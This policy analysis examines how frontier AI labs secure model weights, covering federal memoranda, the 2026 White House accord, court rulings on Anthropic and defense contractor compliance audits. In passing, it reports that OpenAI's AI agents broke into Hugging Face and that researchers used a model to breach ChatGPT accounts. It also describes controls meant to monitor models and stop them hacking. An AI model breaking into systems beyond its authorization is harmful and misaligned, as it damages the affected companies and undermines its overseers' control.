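The second reply works much better for SL3 than for SL4 and SL5, where most of the new requirements are and experts disagree about what is enough. An assessor can check that a building has two locked doors, but it is harder to certify that a lab could defeat an intelligence service whose methods are secret. A good penetration test can show that a lab isn't ready, but it can't prove that the lab is ready, because other attackers might get in where the testers failed.

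The government accredits its own SCIFs, but in the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues assign accreditation to the company's chief security officer or a site security manager. They had little choice, since a voluntary standard can't assign work to a federal agency. But this arrangement brings back the self-assessment that failed among defense contractors, and a security chief may find it hard to reject a building that the company has already paid for and needs to open.

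## The case for voluntary security with government help

A lab that adopts a standard voluntarily has to check its own compliance. Some people think this is acceptable if the government helps with what a private company can't do alone. Mitch and colleagues gave this approach their lowest rating for security, but it is broadly what the US government chose in 2026.

### Why leave it to the labs

A lab's engineers know where the weights are, which programs read them, and which old servers have been neglected. A regulator would have to learn this from them, and its knowledge would soon be out of date because labs may change their systems every week. A fixed checklist also takes engineers away from other security work. They might spend a week documenting that an encryption product has federal validation instead of removing permissions that employees no longer need, though removing permissions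 may do more to prevent a theft. The Defense Department has made a similar argument about red tape in its own program. A lab also has its own reason to protect its weights, since it paid for the training and a competitor could use a stolen copy to take its customers.

Labs can act quickly when they want to. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express in November 2026, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work that August. A regulator would probably struggle to arrange that. But OpenAI did it only after its own AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July.

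The complaint about checklists is a good argument against precise rules, but not against a law that sets flexible goals. The case for a purely voluntary system therefore depends mostly on whether labs have enough reason to protect themselves.

### What the presidential memorandum offers

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. Most of it is about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. One paragraph directs the heads of the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. They had 120 days, until October 3. The paragraph mentions distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on the original's answers.

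The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises in which a team plays the attacker;
- help with vetting personnel;
- joint research on security that companies can't undertake alone;
- better physical and computer security for data centers;
- technical support similar to what defense contractors receive.

This list is sensible, because the NSA has intelligence on foreign hackers that no company can buy, and the Energy Department oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Joint research could also help with problems no single lab can solve, such as making chips that keep model weights secret.

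However, the memorandum says only that the partnerships "may" include these things. It provides no money itself and does not entitle any company to help. It also requires nothing from companies in return, so a lab could accept the intelligence reports and decline to let anyone test its network.

The memorandum is tougher on companies that sell to the national security agencies. Unless they grant a waiver, the agencies must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Another calls for security measures that keep the agencies' AI systems confidential. A supplier with persistently poor security might therefore lose its contracts, but this penalty can't affect a lab that has no such contracts.

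### How help with vetting might work

The memorandum's only provision on vetting is the phrase "assisting with personnel vetting". It doesn't specify which employees the government would vet, which files it would search, or who would decide what to do about a warning.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This might avoid a problem with the law in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the applicant request a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because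 nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Congress could also exempt a few sensitive jobs from them.

Just Security would match the vetting to the person's access:

| Access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Most employees | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities | A closer look at foreign contacts, travel and financial ties |
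| The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | Something close to a clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

A lab could do most of the checks in the first two rows itself. The government's help would matter most in the third row, where it could be thorough because so few people are involved.

### Testing models before release

The government also offers to test models. On May 5, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements that give it access to several leading developers' models before release, according to the consultancy EY. In an order on June 2, the president asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

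By its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing (The National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026). It also creates a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, in which the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

The administration finished its testing framework by early August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

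These tests could show the government which models a foreign state would most want to steal, but not whether it could steal them. That would require testing the lab's defenses. Keeping some of the results secret makes sense because a published list of a model's hacking abilities would help attackers. But the secrecy leaves outsiders with very little evidence on whether voluntary cooperation works.

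### The accord of September 29

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to four layers of control. In December, officials met the companies and agreed on target dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

| Layer | What the company promises | Target date |
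|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking into systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | To have an outsider assess the controls | December 31, 2026 |
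| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | First meeting by January 31, 2027 |

All four layers concern the behavior of the models. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), mentions cybersecurity as one of the areas in which a company should monitor its models. This monitoring could help somewhat to protect the weights, since a system that detects an AI agent entering the wrong server might also detect a thief who has taken control of that agent. But a lab could pass an audit of every control in the accord even if any employee could steal the weights.

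Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that this leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

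The accord might still acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". But the accord doesn't address theft, so neither route would do much to protect model weights unless someone added new terms.

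### What labs already do

Labs have done a good deal to protect themselves without defense contractor rules. According to a November 2026 Financial Times investigation, summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces." Its head of corporate security, who joined in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes a former director of the NSA. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council. At Meta, the team working on the most advanced AI has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

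People who have spent their careers recruiting or catching spies should be good at noticing when someone is trying to recruit a researcher. But they can't bring the government's current files with them, so hiring them doesn't replace the help the memorandum offers.

The labs also publish frameworks that link a model's security to how dangerous it is. In 2025, they were open about the limits of these frameworks. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy that May, Anthropic designed the security for its most capable model mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, not sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale and went no higher than SL4, even for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed kinds of controls, such as layered defenses and restricted access.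 A company can revise its framework whenever it likes, and a framework that leaves out foreign intelligence services doesn't cover the attackers that most worry advocates of stricter rules.

### The warnings at OpenAI

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

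One concern was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of code may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Employees had also worried about research documents on Slack and GitHub. Three people said the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified.

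OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository doesn't contain the model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also said its response to recent events showed the security program "doing its job". Those events include the arrest of an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room.

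If the point about the weights is right, the employees were mostly describing a risk to research ideas, which are valuable but aren't a working model. The sources were also anonymous, and people who complained and felt ignored may remember mainly the worst moments. Still, outsiders have got in. A hacker took details about GPT-4 in 2023, though OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In July 2026, according to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and then reached internal systems, including the shared repository. If three researchers could do that, an intelligence service presumably could too.

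In late October, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic account records.

### Whether labs have enough reason to spend

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. IFP and Aschenbrenner described the same problem, which can arise even when no one is careless, because a lab bears all the expense and delay of its security but receives only part of the benefit.

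Suppose the theft of a model would cost the lab $2 billion in lost business and the rest of the country $20 billion, and a $500 million security program would reduce the chance of theft from 30 percent to 20 percent. The program would save the lab $200 million on average, so the lab would lose money by paying for it. It would save the country as a whole, including the lab, $2.2 billion on average, more than four times what it costs. These numbers are invented, but a lab will spend too little on security whenever enough of the harm from a theft falls on other people.

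The lab's own loss could also be much smaller than $2 billion. A state that gave the stolen weights to its companies would create a new competitor, but an intelligence service that used them only for hacking wouldn't take any of the lab's customers. If nobody found out about the theft, the lab's reputation wouldn't suffer either. The claim that labs stand to lose the most from theft is therefore weakest in the cases that matter most for national security.

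Government help can give a lab good reason to invest in security. If the government covered $350 million of the program, the lab would pay $150 million for a benefit worth $200 million. Threat intelligence might also persuade a lab that theft is more likely than it thought. Offering help is therefore reasonable even if one doubts that labs will protect themselves, but the help has to cover the gap between the program's cost and its value to the lab. It also can't easily make up for lost time, which a lab in a race may value most.

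Investors could push for or against tighter security. Before listing its shares in November, Anthropic warned in its filing that it expected people to keep applying for jobs under false identities and that states might pressure its staff. Shareholders who read this may demand better security. But they may also demand faster growth, and Reuters noted that additional security could complicate the two companies' plans to go public.

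Labs would find it easier to spend more on security if their competitors did the same. The accord's signatories meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on how to secure model weights. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Even without that risk, a lab could break the agreement and move faster than the others. A law that applied to every lab would deal with both problems, but the labs would no longer set their own security rules.

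## Whether the law reaches privately made model weights

The United States so far has no law requiring AI labs to secure privately made model weights. The defense rules can't simply be applied to those weights, because they protect information that belongs to the government or that someone makes or holds on its behalf. A model that a lab trains with its investors' money and sells to private customers is normally neither classified information nor controlled unclassified information (CUI), even if a foreign state wants to obtain it.

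### What counts as classified information or CUI

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), lets an official classify information only if it meets every condition in section 1.1. One condition concerns the damage a leak would do. Another requires that the US government own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. A model that would be very dangerous in foreign hands could easily meet the first of these conditions and still fail the second.

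Regulating a lab wouldn't give the government "control" of its weights, because the White House order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. The government would have a better chance of classifying information that someone produces for it. If the Defense Department paid a lab to train a model for military use, the department could probably classify the result.

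The definition of CUI in section 2002.4 of eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), which NIST reproduces in its glossary, requires a tie to the government. It also explicitly excludes information that a company keeps "in its own systems" and that neither came from an agency nor was made or held for one, a description that fits a lab's weights fairly well.

The line is harder to draw once a lab adapts a model for the government. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that when a lab uses government money to fine-tune a commercial model (train it further for a particular purpose), the government may claim that the new weights were "developed under contract". The department's rules on data rights deal with software and technical data, and they fit weights badly. The article also says that a model trained on CUI may produce answers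 that are themselves CUI. One could argue the same about its weights, since models memorize some of their training data. No regulation clearly answers either question, but both concern the adapted version, and the original weights would stay private.

### The nuclear exception

The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* notes in its glossary that classified information has a second legal basis, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act protects a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of these materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The government doesn't have to own the data for the act to apply. If a physicist worked out a bomb design on her own at home, the design would be Restricted Data as soon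 as she finished it, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

The government has rarely used this power against private citizens. In 1979 it obtained a preliminary injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the government can use the act to silence someone who never had access to its secrets. In 2001 the Energy Department classified privately developed information about enriching uranium with lasers.

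Congress could try to copy this for AI, for example by declaring that the weights of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing are restricted from the moment they exist, and making it a crime to give them to anyone without a clearance. A lab couldn't avoid the rule by turning down government business. In one respect, weights would suit such a law better than nuclear designs do, because a lab can keep its weights secret and still sell the model's answers.

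Applying a similar law to model weights would be considerably difficult, though. Atomic weapons are a narrow subject, while a general-purpose model is useful for almost everything, and a threshold based on training compute would become outdated as labs learned to train equally good models with less of it. The law would have to either ban the publication of powerful open models or exempt it, and an exemption would leave some dangerous weights free for anyone to download. Some courts have treated computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment, but whether weights count as speech isn't settled. A company could also demand compensation if secrecy made its property worthless. Congress had few private owners to consider when it passed its first atomic energy law in 1946, because nearly all nuclear work in the country already belonged to the government.

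### The other legal levers

The government can also use powers that don't depend on whether the weights are classified or CUI.

| Lever | What the government could compel | Labs it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in a defense contract | Security standards, inspections and incident reports for the systems the contract covers | Those that sign |
| A condition on federal land, power or loans | Standards and inspections at the site that gets the help | Those that accept the help |
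| Export control law | A license before weights, or access to them, go to foreigners | All US labs |
| The Defense Production Act | Priority for the government's orders, and answers to its questions | All US labs |
| A new statute | Whatever Congress chose, within the Constitution | All that the statute covers |

A contract can set strict requirements because the lab has agreed to them. Section 1513, which requires security rules for the Defense Department's AI, relies on contracts, and IFP's proposed land and power deal would work in much the same way.

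Export control law applies to a lab without its agreement. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a letter of June 12, 2026, in which the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Biden administration had tried a more general approach in January 2025, with a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Export law is well suited to stopping a lab from sending its weights abroad but poorly suited to making it guard them against theft, since a company whose weights are stolen hasn't exported them in any ordinary sense. The government can attach security conditions to an export license, but a lab that keeps its weights in the United States and away from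 foreign nationals doesn't need one.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept and prioritize orders that the national defense requires, and can collect information about industry. President Biden used the power to collect information in 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The power over orders came up in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to make it supply its model Claude without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government might try to order a model on the condition that the lab train it under strict security, but this would stretch a law designed to get goods delivered. The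 act seems much better suited to finding out how secure a lab is than to making it more secure.

### What the labs have already signed

In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department's chief AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal for the department's classified network in late February 2026, within hours of the department's break with Anthropic.

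The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that DCSA had also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, more than twice the rough estimate given earlier for a Secret facility. In June 2025, Claude received FedRAMP High authorization and Defense Department approval for cloud work involving CUI.

Anthropic described its clearance in evidence for its lawsuit against the department. DCSA doesn't publish a list of cleared companies, so outsiders can't easily tell which other labs have a clearance. A lab with models on a classified network may not need its own clearance. The department has used Anthropic's models through partner companies' platforms, and another lab could presumably rely on a partner's clearance in the same way.

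According to the court record, the department has used "Claude Gov", a set of models made for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic hands over a finished model, and the department and cloud companies test it before use. After that, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what the department asks it. Each new version is a new model that replaces the old one.

This separation protects the department's secrets from Anthropic but does little to protect Anthropic's weights from a foreign state. The lab still trains its models on its own systems, and nothing in the court's account suggests that the clearance or the cloud authorization covers those systems. A thief who broke into them could take the commercial model, which is probably about as capable, without accessing a classified network.

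Section 1513 might change this, because it covers "all associated components" involved in developing a system that the department acquires. If a lab made its government model by fine-tuning its commercial one, the department could argue that the commercial weights are one of those components. The lab could reply that Congress also wanted the rules narrowly tailored. The text in AGORA supports both arguments, and the department hasn't yet written the contract clause, in which it would have to choose between them.

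### When Anthropic and the department fell out

In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. According to Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the company's models being insecure.

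When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. On March 3, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and two days later the Department of War gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The department also canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

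Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On August 27, the California court struck down the designation based on a statute about sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge found that Anthropic was not an adversary and that the government had punished it for its opinions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected for the America First Policy Institute that the judge had overlooked what the department must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on in military operations.

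On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's explanation that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

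The two courts also saw the technology differently. By the time the appeals court ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, push updates. The California judge is more convincing about updates, since the department tests each new model before using it. But whoever trains a model decides a good deal about how it behaves, so a customer that needs the next version has some reason to worry.

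The dispute shows a weakness in any security rule that depends on a contract, although it had nothing to do with theft. If the department's agreements had required Anthropic to protect its weights to a high standard, canceling them would have ended that requirement too, perhaps after a transition of up to six months. The weights would still have been just as valuable to a thief. In April, during that transition, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered so useful for hacking that it released it only to selected partners for defensive work.

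The break was only partial. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos that spring, and the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government. A security clause in some other agreement could therefore have survived, but that would have depended on which officials still wanted to do business with the company.

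Losing defense work was also a limited threat. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. The judges were skeptical about the damage to its reputation, noting that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. The ban reaches other contractors only through clauses in their own contracts, and covers products they use "as part of the performance of the contract". *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's note, reports that the government's lawyers had told the California court that, under the designation at issue there, contractors could still use Claude for other work.

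The ruling may make labs warier of defense contracts. The National Law Review suggested that, by the majority's logic, the government could designate an ordinary software company because the company can cut off a customer that doesn't pay. The ruling might also help the department if it wanted to use exclusion to improve security. A lab whose poor defenses let a spy tamper with a model seems closer to what Congress had in mind than a lab that openly restricts its product. The department could threaten to exclude such a lab from its whole supply chain, including products that other contractors build on the lab's models. It still couldn't make the lab fix anything if the lab was prepared to give up that business.

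### What would settle the question

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers practically every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought this one had a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Even if Anthropic wins, the decision will concern the department's power to exclude a supplier, not any power to protect the supplier's weights.

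For labs that sell to the Defense Department, the contract clause under Section 1513 will matter more. If it covers the commercial model behind a government version, it will apply to the lab's main systems for as long as the contract lasts. A clause that covers only the delivered copy won't protect the weights most exposed to theft.

Only a new statute could impose a full set of security requirements on a lab that has no defense contracts and wants no federal land or loans. Congress could write one without copying the nuclear law, by leaving the weights as private property and requiring their owner to guard them, as it already does with the operators of nuclear plants and high-voltage power lines. Courts would probably accept this more readily than a law that made the weights a state secret, because a rule about physical and computer security doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

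## Whether compliance has kept contractors secure

A statute that copied the defense rules would be worth passing only if the rules work. The Defense Department first told contractors to follow SP 800-171 in 2015, long enough ago to look for results. Most of the public evidence concerns whether contractors did what they promised. Less of it covers whether foreign states stole from them anyway, and hardly any covers whether the firms that followed the rules lost fewer secrets.

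### Audits of contractors

In June 2018, the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting CUI on their own networks. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) covered ten contractors and found security weaknesses at every one whose controls it tested. Seven didn't enforce multi-factor login, seven allowed weak passwords, and six were slow to fix known flaws in their systems. The audit came out 18 months after the deadline for meeting the standard.

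Some of the contractors had decided for themselves not to follow a requirement, though they were supposed to get the department's permission before departing from the standard. A system administrator at one firm told the auditors that multi-factor login was a financial hardship for small businesses. An official at another thought it unnecessary because the building had strong physical security.

The Defense Department's contracting offices had no process for checking whether a firm met the security standard, before or after it won a contract. They didn't always know which contracts involved controlled unclassified information (CUI), so the department couldn't tell how much of its information contractors held.

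Ten contractors are too few to show how common these problems were, especially as the auditors didn't choose them at random. But later audits found similar problems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarized five audits from between 2018 and 2023 that covered 29 contractors and produced 116 recommendations. In all five, the auditors found that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance. As of October 2023, 24 recommendations about overseeing compliance were still open, some after four years. One of the five audits, from 2020, dealt with AI data and technology. It covered only two contractors but led to 14 recommendations.

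In late 2020, the Department of Defense (DoD) began requiring contractors to submit a score for how well they met SP 800-171, and contracting officers had to verify that they had done so. However, the rule did not apply to existing contracts unless the department extended them, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*, which examined universities and research firms.

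Officials could at least check the scores. *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard* (Friedman, 2022) reported in March 2022 that DIBCAC's parent agency planned to evaluate them. That November, David McKeown, a senior Pentagon cybersecurity official, said the department's assessments showed that most vendors failed the standard, according to Government Executive's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities* (2022).

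A firm can fail by missing a single requirement, so McKeown's remark doesn't show how far short most firms fell. A private assessor's 2019 report, available through Inside Cybersecurity, suggests the gap was once very large. The firms in it had implemented 39 percent of the controls on average, and none had implemented all of them. These firms knew about the rule and wanted to comply, so the average for all contractors may have been lower.

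*Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) gives the center's own list of the requirements contractors most often missed, with validated encryption first and multi-factor login second. In May 2026, DIBCAC's director, Nick DelRosso, said contractors struggled most with the same two. He told Federal News Network's *Risk & Compliance Exchange 2026* (2026) that encryption is hard to fix quickly because a firm depends on its suppliers. If their products don't support validated encryption, the firm has to replace them, and if they do, turning it on can break other things. AI labs would have the same problem because they buy their chips and much of their cloud computing from other companies.

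### What the False Claims Act cases uncovered

Under the False Claims Act, the Justice Department can seek three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money they recover.

The clearest case of a wrong score comes from MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021, the company reported a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022, a consultant told it that its real score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

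MORSECORP took 11 months to correct the score. By then, its head of security had sued under the False Claims Act and the government had served the company with a subpoena. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement* says the lawsuit alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply. In the March 2025 settlement, the company admitted the facts about its scores. It also admitted that it had gone three years without a proper security plan and had used an outside email host for more than four years without ensuring it met the department's requirements. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) called it the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment.

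The man who sued was also MORSECORP's facility security officer, a post the NISPOM requires at cleared companies, so the company probably had a facility clearance while its unclassified network was in this condition.

ILC Dover and its sister company ILC Astrospace agreed on November 3, 2026 to pay $13 million over contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Their case was less about a false score than about having no valid one. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists the government's allegations:

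- For long periods between 2018 and 2024, the companies lacked the required system security plans.
- They hadn't fully implemented the required controls.
- They didn't draw up or carry out plans to fix the gaps they knew about.
- From February 2023 they kept defense documents with a cloud provider without making sure that it met the required standard.
- From November 2020, ILC Astrospace submitted no current assessment, and ILC Dover submitted one that didn't meet the rules.

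Consultants found security gaps at the companies in November 2018 and again in September 2024, and warned them both times. The government calculated that these gaps would have produced scores of −59 in 2018 and 21 in 2024. CMMC requires 88 for even a conditional pass. The companies' former director of cybersecurity brought the lawsuit. The companies admitted no liability, and the government didn't allege that anyone had broken into their systems.

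Other settlements involve companies of very different sizes:

- Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes propulsion systems, paid $9 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*.
- Raytheon, its parent RTX and the company that bought one of its cybersecurity businesses paid $8.4 million in 2025 over 29 contracts and subcontracts. Alston & Bird reported that a former director of engineering had brought the case.
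- Honeywell Aerospace paid about $2 million in September 2026, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*.
- Aero Turbine and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million after reporting themselves, and got credit for cooperating (the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*).
- LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, paid $507,144 in June 2026 over two Navy contracts, according to Mayer Brown (2026).
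- Swiss Automation, a machine shop that supplied parts to larger contractors, paid $421,234 for allegedly failing to protect drawings of those parts (the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*).

These cases can't show how common false scores are, because most of them began when someone inside the company complained. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counted nine settlements in the first three and a half years of the Justice Department's campaign against cybersecurity fraud, while tens of thousands of contractors may hold CUI. The government might have found only the worst offenders, or only those where an insider complained. The LOGZONE case may be an exception. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) notes that DIBCAC's parent agency helped with the case, and Kiteworks,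 which sells compliance software, attributes it to a routine government audit in *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*.

The cases show the value of rewarding people who report violations. Security staff are often the first to know that a company's claims are false. The whistleblowers at MORSECORP, Raytheon and ILC Dover each received about 18 percent of the settlement in their case, and the ILC Dover whistleblower's share was $2.35 million. But these rewards come from the False Claims Act, which applies only where the government is paying, so a law that regulated a lab's private business would need its own reward for whistleblowers.

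### Checks on the private assessors

To counter false scores, CMMC had outside firms do the assessing. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) looked at 11 of these firms and at the Cyber AB, the private body that authorizes them. The Cyber AB had authorized all 11 without adequately verifying that they had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. For four of them, it hadn't verified that the quality control lead was certified at all. The Defense Department had no process of its own to catch such mistakes.

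This is worrying, but it isn't evidence that the firms gave contractors undeserved certificates. The audit found that the firms had met the other 10 of the 12 authorization conditions, and that DIBCAC had generally made sure the firms' own networks complied with SP 800-171. The inspector general recommended suspending any firm whose quality control lead turned out to be uncertified until the firm could show that its lead was certified. The recommendation was still open in April 2026, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations*.

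There are some signs that contractors took outside assessments more seriously than their own. In a 2026 survey reported by MeriTalk, 63 percent of the contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt, and nearly all had hired help to prepare. The firms that went first were probably the best prepared, so the rest might have done worse. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), the consulting firm CyberSheath found that the median contractor considered itself only 70 percent ready for certification, and that a third of those that had submitted scores in 2026 weren't very confident in them.

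### What foreign states took

In June 2018, the Washington Post reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center that January and February. They took 614 gigabytes of data on submarines and undersea weapons, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile. The data was on the contractor's unclassified network, although officials told the newspaper that it could be considered classified when combined.

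The break-in began within weeks of the deadline for meeting SP 800-171. The officials didn't name the contractor, and it isn't publicly known whether it had met the standard.

The case also shows the risk of relying too much on the size of model weights to expose a theft. A state took more than half a terabyte of data from a company that was supposed to be guarding it, and even a large transfer is noticed only if someone is looking for it.

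Smaller suppliers have been targets too. PubKGroup reports that hackers stole data on the F-35 fighter from an Australian subcontractor in 2016. It also describes a Defense Department study that found large contractors tend to give their subcontractors data they don't need. A lab can make the same mistake with a cloud provider or an outside tester.

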